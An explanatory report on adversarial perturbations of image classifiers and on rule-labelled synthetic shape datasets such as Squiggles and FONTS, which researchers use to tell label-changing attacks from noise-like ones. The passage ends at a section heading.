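# Synthetic shape datasets for telling class-changing adversarial attacks from noise

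## Adversarial perturbations and the problem of the true label

Synthetic shape datasets are collections of computer-drawn pictures, usually of lines, letters or curves, in which a written rule determines the class of every picture. Machine learning researchers use them to study adversarial attacks, which alter a picture to make an image classifier change its answer. An attack can exploit a weakness of the classifier without changing what the picture shows, or it can turn the picture into something else, so that a new answer is correct. It is often hard to tell which has happened with photographs, but with a synthetic dataset a computer can apply the rule to the altered picture to find the correct answer.

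An image classifier is a program that takes the numbers in an image, such as the brightness of each pixel in a grey picture, and returns a class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the network's answers match the labels on a large set of examples. An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to an input so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. In the standard example, a network mistakes a panda for a gibbon after a small change to the image. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes this change as smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, which is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file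 to store. People see no meaningful structure in the change even when it is magnified.

To call a classification wrong, we need a true label to compare it with. An image's true label is the class given by the dataset's labelling rule or, where there is no rule, by human judges. Nobody doubts the true label of the panda image, but doubt arises when the changes to an image get larger.

### Norms and the perturbation budget

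Attackers work under a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attack may make, measured by a stated norm. A norm turns a list of pixel changes into a single size. For example, in a three-pixel picture with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a perturbation that brightens the first pixel by 0.3, leaves the second alone and darkens the third by 0.4 is written δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4).

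- The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that changed. Here it is 2.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(0.3² + 0² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, here 0.4.

The perturbation (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) has an ℓ0 norm of 3 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.52, so it is larger than the previous perturbation by those two measures. It is smaller by the ℓ∞ norm, which is 0.3. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norm it uses. For small colour photographs, a common choice is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets every pixel value change by up to about 3 percent of its range.

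### Projected gradient descent

Attackers usually search for a harmful change within the budget using projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put PGD forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. The attacker needs access to the network's weights and a loss L, a number that is small when the network confidently gives the label y and large when it does not. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the procedure runs as follows.

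1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel the direction, lighter or darker, that would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in that direction.
4. Project: return any pixel that has strayed further than ε from its original value to the edge of the allowed range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check the network's answer.

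In symbols, one round is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)) ), where Π stands for the projection. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04, and the gradient keeps pointing towards lighter. The pixel goes to 0.54, then 0.58, then 0.62, and the projection pulls it back to 0.60. Under an ℓ2 budget the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. (The attack climbs the loss; the word "descent" comes from treating it as descent on the negative loss.)

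Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

The label y in the formula is the one the image had before the attack. The procedure keeps y fixed at every step and never checks whether it is still correct for the perturbed image.

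### What robust error takes for granted

Researchers sum up a network's resistance in its robust error, the share of images for which some perturbation within the budget makes the network miss the label. For a network f:

robust error = average over (x, y) of the maximum, over all Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, of [f(x + Δ) ≠ y]

The square bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Nobody can try every Δ, so the published figure is based on the perturbations found by PGD or an ensemble of stronger attacks.

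This formula again compares the model's answer with the original label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state the assumption behind this comparison. They write O(x) for the label that an ideal judge, a "labelling oracle", would give to x. The usual definition makes sense only if O(x + Δ) = O(x) for every Δ within the budget, meaning that no permitted change alters the true label. Mądry and colleagues had chosen the permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity, with the ℓ∞ limit as a stand-in, and left better notions of similarity to future work. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), on medical scanning, still makes this assumption, treating imperceptibility as what ensures that the content of the image is preserved.

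In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) named the assumption "truth proximity" and grouped existing definitions by what they compare the prediction on the perturbed input with: the original prediction, the original input's true label, or the perturbed input's true label. Only a mismatch with the last guarantees that the classifier has made a mistake. The three definitions agree when the original prediction was correct and truth proximity holds. To test how much they can differ, Diochnos and colleagues used strings of bits labelled by a known rule, where the answer is "yes" only if certain bits are all on. They found that the definitions sometimes gave markedly different measures of robustness. The third comparison is impossible for most real data because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, perturbed inputs usually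 come without labels.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined whether attacked photographs still show their labelled class. It used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with the common perturbation budget of 8/255. Of 10,000 attacked test images, 2,629 fooled the paper's best network. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then classified those 2,629. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that test, 727 images no longer showed their labelled class. For 39 percent of the 727, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, as one would expect if the attack had created a recognisable object of another class. The benchmark had counted all 727 as errors by the network, and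 excluding them raised the network's accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 percent.

The three people were members of the research team, so the exact count deserves little weight. The network was also adversarially trained, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on such networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so an ordinary network might yield far fewer spoiled images. Still, the result shows that a commonly used perturbation budget does not guarantee that an image keeps its original label.

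### Sensitivity and invariance

When a perturbation can change an image's true label, a classifier can fail in two opposite ways. Tramèr and colleagues define both for an image x that the network f classifies correctly, meaning f(x) = O(x), where O(x) is the true label.

A *sensitivity adversarial example* is an image x* with f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, meaning that a change within the budget ε alters the model's prediction. The definition assumes that x* has the same true label as x, but neither condition tests this.

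An *invariance adversarial example* is an image x* with f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), O(x*) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε. The symbol ⊥ stands for "no recognisable class", so the third condition excludes images that the attack has made unrecognisable. The change stays within the budget ε and alters what the picture shows, but the network's classification stays the same. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but networks that training has made too insensitive to small changes still classify it as a 3. Without the size limit, any ordinary digit that the network mistakes for an 8 would count as an invariance adversarial example for every picture of an 8.

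A sensitivity error, in the strict sense, occurs when an attack changes the network's prediction but not the image's true label, and an invariance error occurs when it changes the true label but not the prediction. Checking the true label after the attack distinguishes four main outcomes for an image that the network first classified correctly.

| True label after the attack | Prediction after the attack | What happened | Score under the usual robust error |
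|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Correct answer | Correct |
| Unchanged | Changed | Sensitivity error | Error |
| Changed | Unchanged | Invariance error | Correct |
| Changed | Changed to the new true label | Correct answer | Error |

The usual score is wrong in the last two rows because it rewards a network for missing a real change of class and penalises it for detecting one. The class-changing distance ε* is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's true label. Both rows are empty when the perturbation budget is below ε*, but nobody knows ε* for a photograph.

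### Noise-like, semantic and class-flipping perturbations

The outcomes in the table describe the classifier, so separate terms are useful for what a perturbation does to the picture. A ring with a gap in it can illustrate them. The picture is 60 by 60 pixels, with a background of brightness 0.9. The ring is a line one pixel thick, of brightness 0.1, with a gap of six pixels. An outline is "closed" if it is unbroken and "open" otherwise.

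Making each pixel in the picture 0.05 lighter or darker at random leaves the gap in the ring as visible as before. This perturbation is noise-like because it has no readable structure and changes neither the class-deciding feature nor the true label. If the attacker instead fills in three of the six missing pixels, the ring is still open, but the perturbation is semantic because it acts on the feature that decides the class. Filling in all six is the same kind of change, but it closes the ring and so alters the true label, which makes the perturbation class-flipping.

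A norm does not separate these cases. Closing the ring changes six pixels by 0.8 each, for an ℓ2 norm of about 1.96. The speckle changes 3,600 pixels by 0.05 each, for an ℓ2 norm of 3. An ℓ2 budget of 2 would allow an attacker to close the ring but rule out the harmless speckle. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 would allow the speckle but rule out closing this ring. If the ink were only 0.05 darker than the background, that budget would allow both.

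In photographs also, a change that alters the class can be the same size as one that does not. Tramèr and colleagues show a goldfinch from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, beside a version in which a pineapple has replaced the bird and a version with faint random noise. The two changes have the same ℓ2 norm. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with a rose hip, using the ℓ∞ norm. Noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation leave it a rose hip, while a fourth change of equal size produces a picture of another class. Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure of size that gives more weight to changes that point towards training images of other classes. They also define an adversarial perturbation as one that, among other conditions, leaves the true label unchanged.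 To apply this definition, someone still has to determine whether a given image has kept its true label.

The word "semantic" has a second meaning that can mislead. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) uses the term for images altered by any amount that people still recognize as the same object but the network misclassifies. The attack shifts the hue and saturation of all pixels together and keeps the brightness pattern, so a red car may turn green but remains a car. With at most 1,000 random tries per image, it reduced a standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6 to 5.7 percent. These are sensitivity errors, because the class does not change. Much later work follows this usage. For instance, *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) counts "semantic drift" as a defect of an attack. Tramèr and colleagues,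 however, call the swap of goldfinch for pineapple a semantic perturbation, and this sense fits the half-closed ring.

### Why photographs do not settle the question

Looking at an attacked photograph sometimes shows what the attack did, as with the panda, but this does not work as a general method. The first problem is that some photographs have several valid labels. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, point to an ImageNet picture that prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries. If an attack changes the network's answer from one to the other, it is unclear whether the new answer is a mistake. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for having people rate attacked images, excludes this case by assuming that each image has exactly one correct label. Otherwise, an attacker could claim success by pushing the network towards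 another valid answer.

Nobody has a full description of the process that produces photographs, either. A natural explanation for adversarial errors is that the attacked image has left the data manifold, the set of all images that the data source can produce, so it is unlike those the network was trained on. This is very hard to test for photographs. Lenses distort in different ways and file compression leaves traces, as Kindermans and Staats note, so an image with a faint pattern of odd pixels might or might not belong to the set.

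That leaves human judgement, which is slow and less reliable than it seems. Fazlija and colleagues collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people for about 10,000 images, a little over three ratings per image, and screened the participants for colour blindness and for comprehension of the task. The participants judged whether an image looked modified, which is easier than judging its class. At the suggested rate of £9 an hour, an 18-minute session costs £2.70, so the fees are manageable. The larger difficulty is that new attacks, and therefore new ratings, are needed for every new network, and people can't rate each image during a search that tries thousands of candidates. Tramèr and colleagues, who also found human labels expensive, made one set of altered images and reused it on every network.

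People's answers also depend on how long they look at an image. Elsayed and colleagues showed photographs to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds and found that adversarial perturbations swayed their choice between two classes, although the perturbations were small enough that a person with unlimited time would still see the original class. This makes it hard to say which label is true. A perturbed photograph probably no longer corresponds to any real scene, and Elsayed and colleagues call it "philosophically difficult to define the real object class" of such an image. They chose to define the true label as the one people gave the clean image, and to assume that small changes do not alter it.

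They contrast this with a task such as deciding whether a number is prime, where the right answer is not a matter of opinion. A labelling rule brings a shape dataset closer to that situation. Kindermans and Staats built theirs, called Squiggles, from curves that either cross themselves or do not. A program draws each curve from a short list of numbers and computes its label from the curve's coordinates, so every picture has one label and researchers can generate a practically unlimited supply. When an attack changes the numbers behind a curve, the program recomputes the label, so researchers can check whether it has changed instead of assuming it has not. Because they wrote the generator, they can also say with far more confidence than for a photograph whether an attacked image lies on the data manifold. The rule applies to curves and not to arbitrary grids of pixels, so when an attack alters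 the pixels directly and leaves the manifold, researchers have to establish the true label by some other means.

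## Building a shape dataset whose labels follow from a rule

A dataset for studying attacks needs more than a labelling rule. Its generator, the program that draws the pictures, must also produce enough images for a network, keep them readable for people, and let an attacker change the shape as well as the pixels. Several research groups have built such generators, but they disagree about how close together the classes should lie.

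### What the generator has to provide

The program should compute each label from the latent parameters, the numbers it uses to draw the image, such as an angle or a set of curve coefficients. Otherwise, people or another network must supply the label. In *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025), a network supplies it. The method adjusts the parameters of an outline until an image classifier assigns it a chosen class, such as tench or golden retriever. The parameters are known, but the label is the classifier's own output, so nobody can use these shapes to show that the classifier is wrong.

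The generator should also be able to draw unlimited new images, so that researchers studying attacks can rule out a shortage of training examples as the cause of a network's errors. Kindermans and Staats trained each main Squiggles network on 66,355,200 curves without repeating one. They tuned their training settings first and then generated fresh curves for the experiments, so the tuning could not have favoured the test images. Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018), by contrast, used a generator with a limited supply of images in *Exploring Adversarial Examples*. It draws straight lines through the centre of a small black-and-white picture and can produce only 170 to 10,998 different pictures, depending on the settings, so they trained their networks on all of them.

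People should be able to do the task by eye. An adversarial error is striking only if a person would have given the right answer, and people may have to label an image after an attack changes its pixels. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, gave up this property. Their data are points on two concentric spheres, usually in 500 dimensions, and a point's class is the sphere it lies on. The rule is very simple, but no one can look at such a point and name its class. Kindermans and Staats add that "imperceptible change" has no meaning here, because the points do not represent images or sounds.

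In *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, Vemishetty and Arora (2025) built a dataset of simple shapes to test programs that draw pictures from written descriptions. They started from dSprites, an older collection of small shapes, but left out its heart because people define a heart shape in various ways. They could not redraw dSprites at a higher resolution because its original code is no longer available. Their dataset has 1,400,388 images of squares, circles and triangles with known sizes and positions. It does not define any change that turns one shape into another, so it cannot be used to study class-flipping perturbations. The missing dSprites code is a good reason to publish the generator along with the images, as Kindermans and Staats did.

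The last requirement is a differentiable path from the latent parameters to the pixels. A step is differentiable if a tiny change in its input produces a proportionate change in its output, at a rate that the program can calculate. If every step has this property, the chain rule of calculus carries the gradient of the loss L back from the image X to the latent parameters z:

∂L/∂z = ∂L/∂X · ∂X/∂z

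An attacker can then run PGD on z instead of on the pixels. As long as z stays within its permitted range, the generator could have drawn every image the attack produces, so each one is on-manifold. An attack on the pixels may end off-manifold.

*Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* uses a dataset called CLEVR-Singles, which consists of computer-rendered scenes with a single block in one of eight colours. The colour is the class, and the block's shape, size, material and position vary without affecting it. Instead of using the renderer to change these attributes, Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues trained a neural network called AttGAN to redraw a given picture with different ones. When they pushed it towards unfamiliar combinations, AttGAN sometimes drew several objects in different colours, although its training images contained only one object each.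 Such a picture has no correct label among the eight colours. An exact renderer could not fail in this way, because it would still draw one block in the colour it was given.

### Squiggles: from coefficients to a labelled picture

Squiggles comes in two versions, Taylor and SineNet, which differ only in the formula for the curve. Both formulas give a position (x, y) for each number t, like the position of a moving pen at time t.

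The Taylor version uses a sum of powers of t:

x(t) = a₁t + a₂t²/2! + … + a₇t⁷/7!

y(t) = b₁t + b₂t²/2! + … + b₇t⁷/7!

Here 2! = 2 × 1 = 2, 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and so on. The 14 coefficients are the latent parameters. The program picks each at random between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely, then moves the pen from t = −3 to t = 3.

For example, let a₁ = −1, a₃ = 1 and b₂ = 1, with all other coefficients zero. Then x(t) = −t + t³/6 and y(t) = t²/2. The pen is at the same height at times t and −t, and its two horizontal positions are mirror images, so the curve crosses itself where x(t) = 0. This happens at t = ±√6, or about ±2.45, and forms a loop with two short tails. If a₃ drops to 0.5, the curve would cross itself at t = ±√12, or about ±3.46, but the pen stops before then, so the loop stays open. The class changes at a₃ = 2/3, where the two ends of the curve meet.

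SineNet adds up 300 waves instead:

x(t) = a₁ sin(ω₁t + φ₁) + … + a₃₀₀ sin(ω₃₀₀t + φ₃₀₀)

The formula for y(t) is the same with b in place of a. Each wave therefore has four latent parameters (two heights a and b, a frequency ω and a starting phase φ), which makes 1,200 in all. The program draws the heights and frequencies from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and the phases uniformly between 0 and 2π. It then moves the pen from t = −2 to t = 2. The method is called SineNet because the formula is also that of a small neural network with one input, two outputs and a single layer of sine functions between them. SineNet curves wind about more than Taylor curves.

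Both versions use the same code from this point on. The program evaluates the formula at 100 evenly spaced values of t and joins the resulting points in order with 99 straight segments. The geometry library Shapely then tests whether this chain of segments crosses itself, and the program labels the curve "self-intersecting" if it does and "non-intersecting" otherwise.

The principle behind the test is simple. Two segments AB and CD cross if C and D lie on opposite sides of the line through A and B, and A and B lie on opposite sides of the line through C and D. To find the side on which C lies, a program can compute

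(Bx − Ax)(Cy − Ay) − (By − Ay)(Cx − Ax)

which is positive if C is to the left of the direction from A to B and negative if it is to the right. A chain of 99 segments has 4,753 pairs that are not neighbours, so checking them all one by one is laborious. Kindermans and Staats found that labelling curves during training took more time than the training itself, and they therefore generated their datasets in advance.

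Replacing a smooth curve with straight segments can occasionally create or remove a crossing. The labels were not corrected for this, because the picture, like the label, depends only on the 100 points, and such a curve would be hard to classify anyway. The label is therefore always correct for the chain of segments, but not always for the original smooth curve.

The program turns the points into a picture of 60 by 60 pixels as follows.

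1. Enlarge or shrink the curve until its longer side, horizontal or vertical, measures 0.8, and centre it in a square with sides of length 1.
2. For each pixel, measure the distance d to each of the 100 points, in pixel widths, and calculate exp(−d²).
3. Use the largest of these 100 values as the brightness of the pixel.

A pixel exactly on a point gets the full brightness of 1. Brightness falls to about 0.37 one pixel width away and about 0.02 two pixel widths away, so each point becomes a small soft dot on a black background. Kindermans and Staats used the largest value instead of the sum because a sum would make tight loops, where many points lie close together, so bright that the rest of the curve would look faded. A sum would also tend to make the pixels at a crossing brighter than the rest of the line, and a network could rely on those bright spots instead of following the curve.

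The renderer draws only the points, not the segments between them. In the example with a₃ = 1, the last two points at each end are about 2.9 pixel widths apart, and the brightness halfway between them is only about 0.12. The fast-moving ends of a Taylor curve can therefore look dotted, and a person has to join the dots to see a crossing there.

The soft dots also add shading that people cannot see but a network could learn from. In exact arithmetic, exp(−d²) never reaches zero, so every pixel would carry a trace of its distance from the curve. The program uses 32-bit numbers, so values below 2⁻¹⁵⁰ are rounded to zero and the shading ends about 10.2 pixel widths from the nearest point. That is still far beyond where the eye can detect it. Rounding the finished images to the 256 grey levels of an ordinary image file would reduce this distance to about 2.5 pixel widths.

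Each step from coefficients to pixels is continuous, and differentiable except at isolated kinks, such as where a pixel is equally far from two points. In the example, raising a₃ by 0.01 moves each end of the curve sideways by 0.01 × 3³/6 = 0.045, about half a pixel in the finished picture, and the program can calculate how much each pixel brightens or darkens. The label, however, stays constant as a₃ falls from 1 towards 2/3 and then switches at once, so it has no gradient to show the direction of the boundary. Researchers can recompute the label for any coefficients, but they have to search for the boundary.

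### FONTS: letters with a label chosen in advance

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J. They used 1,000 typefaces from Google's public collection, after removing by hand those that consisted of symbols or did not display correctly. They generated 112 random transformations of each letter in each typeface, for a total of 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels.

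Six numbers describe a transformation, and the program picks each one evenly from a fixed range:

- two translations, t₁ and t₂, which shift the letter, from −0.2 to 0.2
- two shears, λ₁ and λ₂, which slant it, from −0.5 to 0.5
- a scale s, from 0.75 to 1.15
- a rotation r, from −90 to 90 degrees

Together they define a map from a position (x, y) to a position (u, v):

u = s(cos r − λ₁ sin r)x + s(λ₁ cos r − sin r)y + t₁

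v = s(sin r + λ₂ cos r)x + s(cos r − λ₂ sin r)y + t₂

With r = 90 degrees, s = 1 and the other four numbers at zero, this reduces to u = −y and v = x, a quarter turn. For each pixel of the new picture, a spatial transformer uses the map to find the matching place in the original letter and blends the brightness of the pixels around that place. Blending makes the result change smoothly with the six numbers, so the decoder, as Stutz and colleagues call the part that turns latent parameters into an image, is differentiable.

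The letter and the typeface are also latent parameters, but they are chosen from a list and so have no gradient. An attacker who works on the latent parameters keeps both fixed and adjusts the six numbers. The FONTS program starts with the class label and draws a picture to match, whereas the Squiggles program draws a curve and then tests which class it belongs to.

Stutz and colleagues were aware that moving along the data manifold can change what an image shows. They define an on-manifold adversarial example for an image with label y as an altered version x̃ that the network f classifies wrongly, f(x̃) ≠ y, although y is still the most probable class:

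p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′

Here p(y | x̃) is the probability that x̃ belongs to class y, given how the data arise. They treat the condition as met on FONTS because the letter stays fixed. This is reasonable for most letters, since an A remains an A when it slants or shrinks. But the rotation can reach 90 degrees, and an I with broad serifs looks like an H when it lies on its side. The program would still label this image I, though a network that predicted H would not be obviously wrong.

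FONTS images are also less varied than their number suggests, because the program can produce any number of transformations but only 1,000 versions of each letter. Stutz and colleagues put 960,000 images in the training set and 160,000 in the test set. Each typeface accounts for 1,120 images, and 960,000 is not a multiple of 1,120, so they cannot have reserved whole typefaces for testing. High accuracy on the test set may therefore show only that a network can classify letters at new angles and sizes in typefaces it was trained on.

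### Classes that touch and classes that lie apart

In Squiggles, gradually changing the coefficients can turn one class into the other, as happens in the example when a₃ passes 2/3, but no gradual change of the latent parameters in FONTS turns an A into a B.

| Dataset | Source of the label | Can people read it? | Do the classes touch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles (Kindermans and Staats) | Test for a crossing in the chain of 100 points | Yes, except for very small crossings | Yes |
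| FONTS (Stutz and colleagues) | Letter chosen before drawing | Yes, except for a few rotated letters | No, by design |
| Centred lines (Kügler and colleagues) | Angle of the line: one class from 0 to 40 degrees, the other elsewhere | Yes, except near the limits | Yes, at 0 and 40 degrees |
| Concentric spheres (Gilmer and colleagues) | Distance from the centre: 1.0 or 1.3 | No | No |
| CLEVR-Singles (Gokhale and colleagues) | Colour chosen before rendering | Yes | No, eight separate colours |

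Separate classes make an on-manifold attack easy to judge. An attacker who moves a point along the inner sphere can't change its class, so every wrong answer is a sensitivity error and nobody has to recompute the label. The spheres have radii of 1.0 and 1.3, so every point on the inner sphere is 0.3 from the nearest point on the outer one. Gilmer and colleagues called their choice of 1.3 arbitrary and did not study in detail how the size of the gap affects the results.

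Kindermans and Staats object that this arrangement leaves no images near the boundary, so researchers cannot measure how far an image is from it or tell whether a network failed on a hard case or an easy one. They also consider the assumption of separate classes unrealistic. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, some 7s are indistinguishable from 1s. The sideways I suggests that classes can come close to each other even in a dataset designed to keep them apart.

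The objection is serious for telling class-changing attacks from noise. An invariance error requires a change in the true label, so it can never occur on the manifold if all permitted changes preserve the class. CLEVR-Singles has the same limitation. A red cube can become a red sphere but not a blue cube, and a gradual change from red to blue would pass through shades for which the dataset has no class. Researchers can use such data to study whether a network is too sensitive to irrelevant changes, but not whether its prediction changes when the true class does.

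Touching classes also produce labels that a person could not reliably confirm. Curves with a₃ = 0.66 and a₃ = 0.67 look almost the same, but only the second crosses itself. Some of the crossings in their test images are so hard to see that Kindermans and Staats print them enlarged, mark them in red, and advise zooming in further. A designer can avoid such cases by discarding every sample within a chosen distance of the boundary. This leaves a gap of known width that an attack on the latent parameters can still cross.

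### How a dataset leaks its label

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the class in a particular dataset but is not part of the labelling rule. Shortcuts are a serious problem for research on attacks because a network that relies on one will look vulnerable to noise even if it has learned its training data perfectly.

Closing the six-pixel gap in the ring from the previous section darkens each of those pixels by 0.8, which lowers the sum of the image's pixel values by 4.8. If all rings have the same size and thickness, a program can classify them without looking for a gap. It adds up the pixel values and labels the ring "closed" if the sum is below a threshold halfway between the totals for open and closed rings. This program would make no mistakes on a test set from the same generator.

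An attacker could fool it by darkening each of the picture's 3,600 pixels by slightly more than 2.4/3600, or about 0.0007, which pushes the sum for an open ring past the threshold. That is about a sixth of one grey level in an ordinary image file. A researcher who attacked a network that relied on the same sum would find an invisible, noise-like perturbation that reversed the answer, and might take it as evidence about neural networks in general, even though the cause was the design of the dataset.

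The remedy is to vary the irrelevant features so widely that they no longer indicate the class. A ring of radius r that is one pixel thick contains about 2πr dark pixels, so increasing the radius by one pixel adds about six, as many as closing the gap does. If the radius varies evenly between 10 and 25 pixels in both classes, the number of dark pixels varies by about 94, while the gap changes it by only six. The best threshold on the pixel sum is then right only about 53 percent of the time.

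A designer can run the same test, a pixel-sum baseline, on any shape dataset by adding up the pixels of each training image, choosing the threshold that best separates the classes, and measuring its accuracy on new images. The accuracy should be close to that of always guessing the more common class. For SineNet that is 65.2 percent, the share of curves that do not cross themselves, so a pixel-sum accuracy of 65 percent would be harmless there but worrying in a dataset with classes of equal size. Other simple measurements, such as the ratio of height to width or the position of the darkest region, are worth testing the same way.

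Such baselines only catch shortcuts that the designer has thought of, so it is useful to add a second generator that follows the same labelling rule but draws its shapes differently. A network that has learned the rule should do about as well on the new images, while one that depends on some peculiarity of the first generator should do worse.

Kindermans and Staats ran this check with their two versions of Squiggles.

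| Training images | Accuracy on new images from the same generator | Accuracy on images from the other generator |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 98.95% | 97.59% |
| SineNet | 98.75% | 98.72% |

Kindermans and Staats also trained a classifier to tell Taylor images from SineNet images, and it learned to do so. This check matters because two generators with nearly identical output would produce similar scores in the table whatever the networks had learned. The network trained on SineNet curves was almost as accurate on Taylor curves. The Taylor network's error rate more than doubled on SineNet curves, from 1.05 to 2.41 percent, perhaps because, as the two researchers suggest, SineNet curves are more varied or complex. Both networks have clearly learned something that applies beyond the formula they were trained on.

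The check cannot detect a shortcut that both generators share. Taylor and SineNet use the same 100 points, rescaling and soft dots, so a cue from any of these steps would help a network equally on both. One plausible cue is the amount of ink, because a curve with loops may cover more pixels than one without. Kindermans and Staats are confident that a synthetic dataset avoids such spurious correlations, but their paper does not report a pixel-sum baseline. Ink alone is unlikely to produce accuracies near 99 percent, but a network could still use it to decide doubtful cases. A second generator with a different renderer and matched amounts of ink would be a stricter test.

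CLEVR-Singles is a reason to take this seriously even when the rule is simple. Gokhale and colleagues trained an ordinary network to name the colour of blocks in the northern half of the scene. Its accuracy was 99.81 percent on pictures of the same kind, but 59.90 percent when the blocks were in the southern half, although both halves contained the same two materials. Their training method, which adds pictures with altered attributes, raised the lower figure to 69.49 percent. Position did not predict colour the way ink predicts a closed ring, so this is not strictly a shortcut. But a test set with blocks only in the northern half would not have revealed the problem.

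Researchers can also build a shortcut into a dataset on purpose. Kindermans and Staats propose taking the self-intersecting curves from one generator and the non-intersecting curves from the other. The two generators differ subtly in style, but a network can learn the difference and use it to predict the label without detecting crossings. Because the designer knows the shortcut, such a dataset could test whether methods for explaining a network's decisions can find it, and whether changes to training can stop the network from using it.

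## Finding the smallest change that alters the class

An attack is certain to preserve an image's true label only if its budget is too small to reach another class. For an image x with true label y, Tramèr and colleagues define the class-changing distance as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

This value is the size of the smallest perturbation Δ that gives the image a different recognisable class. O is the ideal judge and ⊥ means "no recognisable class", so smearing an image until nobody can recognise it does not count. The value depends on the image, the norm and the judge, but not on any network.

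### A square outline with a gap

The following example is original to this report. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels shows the outline of a 16 by 16 square, one pixel thick. The 60 pixels of the outline have brightness 1, and the background has brightness 0. The rule labels the picture "closed" if each of those 60 pixels has a brightness of at least 0.5, and "open" otherwise.

Suppose three outline pixels are missing, so their brightness is 0. The smallest change that closes the gap raises each of them to 0.5 and has an ℓ2 norm of 0.5√3, or about 0.87. Opening a complete outline takes a smaller change, because darkening one pixel from 1 to just below 0.5 is enough.

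Changing all 1,024 pixels by 0.1, darkening the stroke and lightening everything else, makes the picture look slightly washed out. The ℓ2 norm of this change is √(1024 × 0.1²) = 3.2, but the label stays the same because the stroke is still at 0.9 and the gap only at 0.1.

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Does the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a three-pixel gap | 3 | 0.87 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Open a complete outline | 1 | just over 0.5 | just over 0.5 | Yes |
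| Change every pixel by 0.1 | 1,024 | 3.2 | 0.1 | No |
| Add a white dot in a corner | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

The ℓ∞ norm sensibly ranks the washed-out picture as the smallest of the four changes, but it wrongly ranks the harmless white dot as larger than either change that flips the class.

### Why no simple distance follows the class

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the judge if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. A single counterexample makes the distance misaligned, and the table contains a counterexample for each norm.

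Misalignment creates a dilemma for anyone who trains a network to ignore small changes. For the outline with the three-pixel gap, a network that learns to ignore only ℓ2 changes smaller than 0.87 may still make a sensitivity error by misclassifying the washed-out picture, which is 3.2 away. If it learns to ignore all changes up to 3.2, it will also ignore the closing of the gap, which is an invariance error.

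Tramèr and colleagues prove in Lemma 4 that designing an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance, a classifier can keep one reference image for each class and assign every new image to the class of its nearest reference. This classifier is always right because the nearest reference is always the one from the image's own class. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance if the distance is set to 0 between two images of the same class and 1 between images of different classes.

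That last distance is useless as a budget because it treats a faint smudge and a complete redrawing alike. The lemma is less of an obstacle for shape datasets, where the labelling rule is already a perfect classifier for the images it covers. Researchers can keep an ordinary norm and use the rule to find the smallest distance at which the class changes.

### Calculating ε* or searching for it

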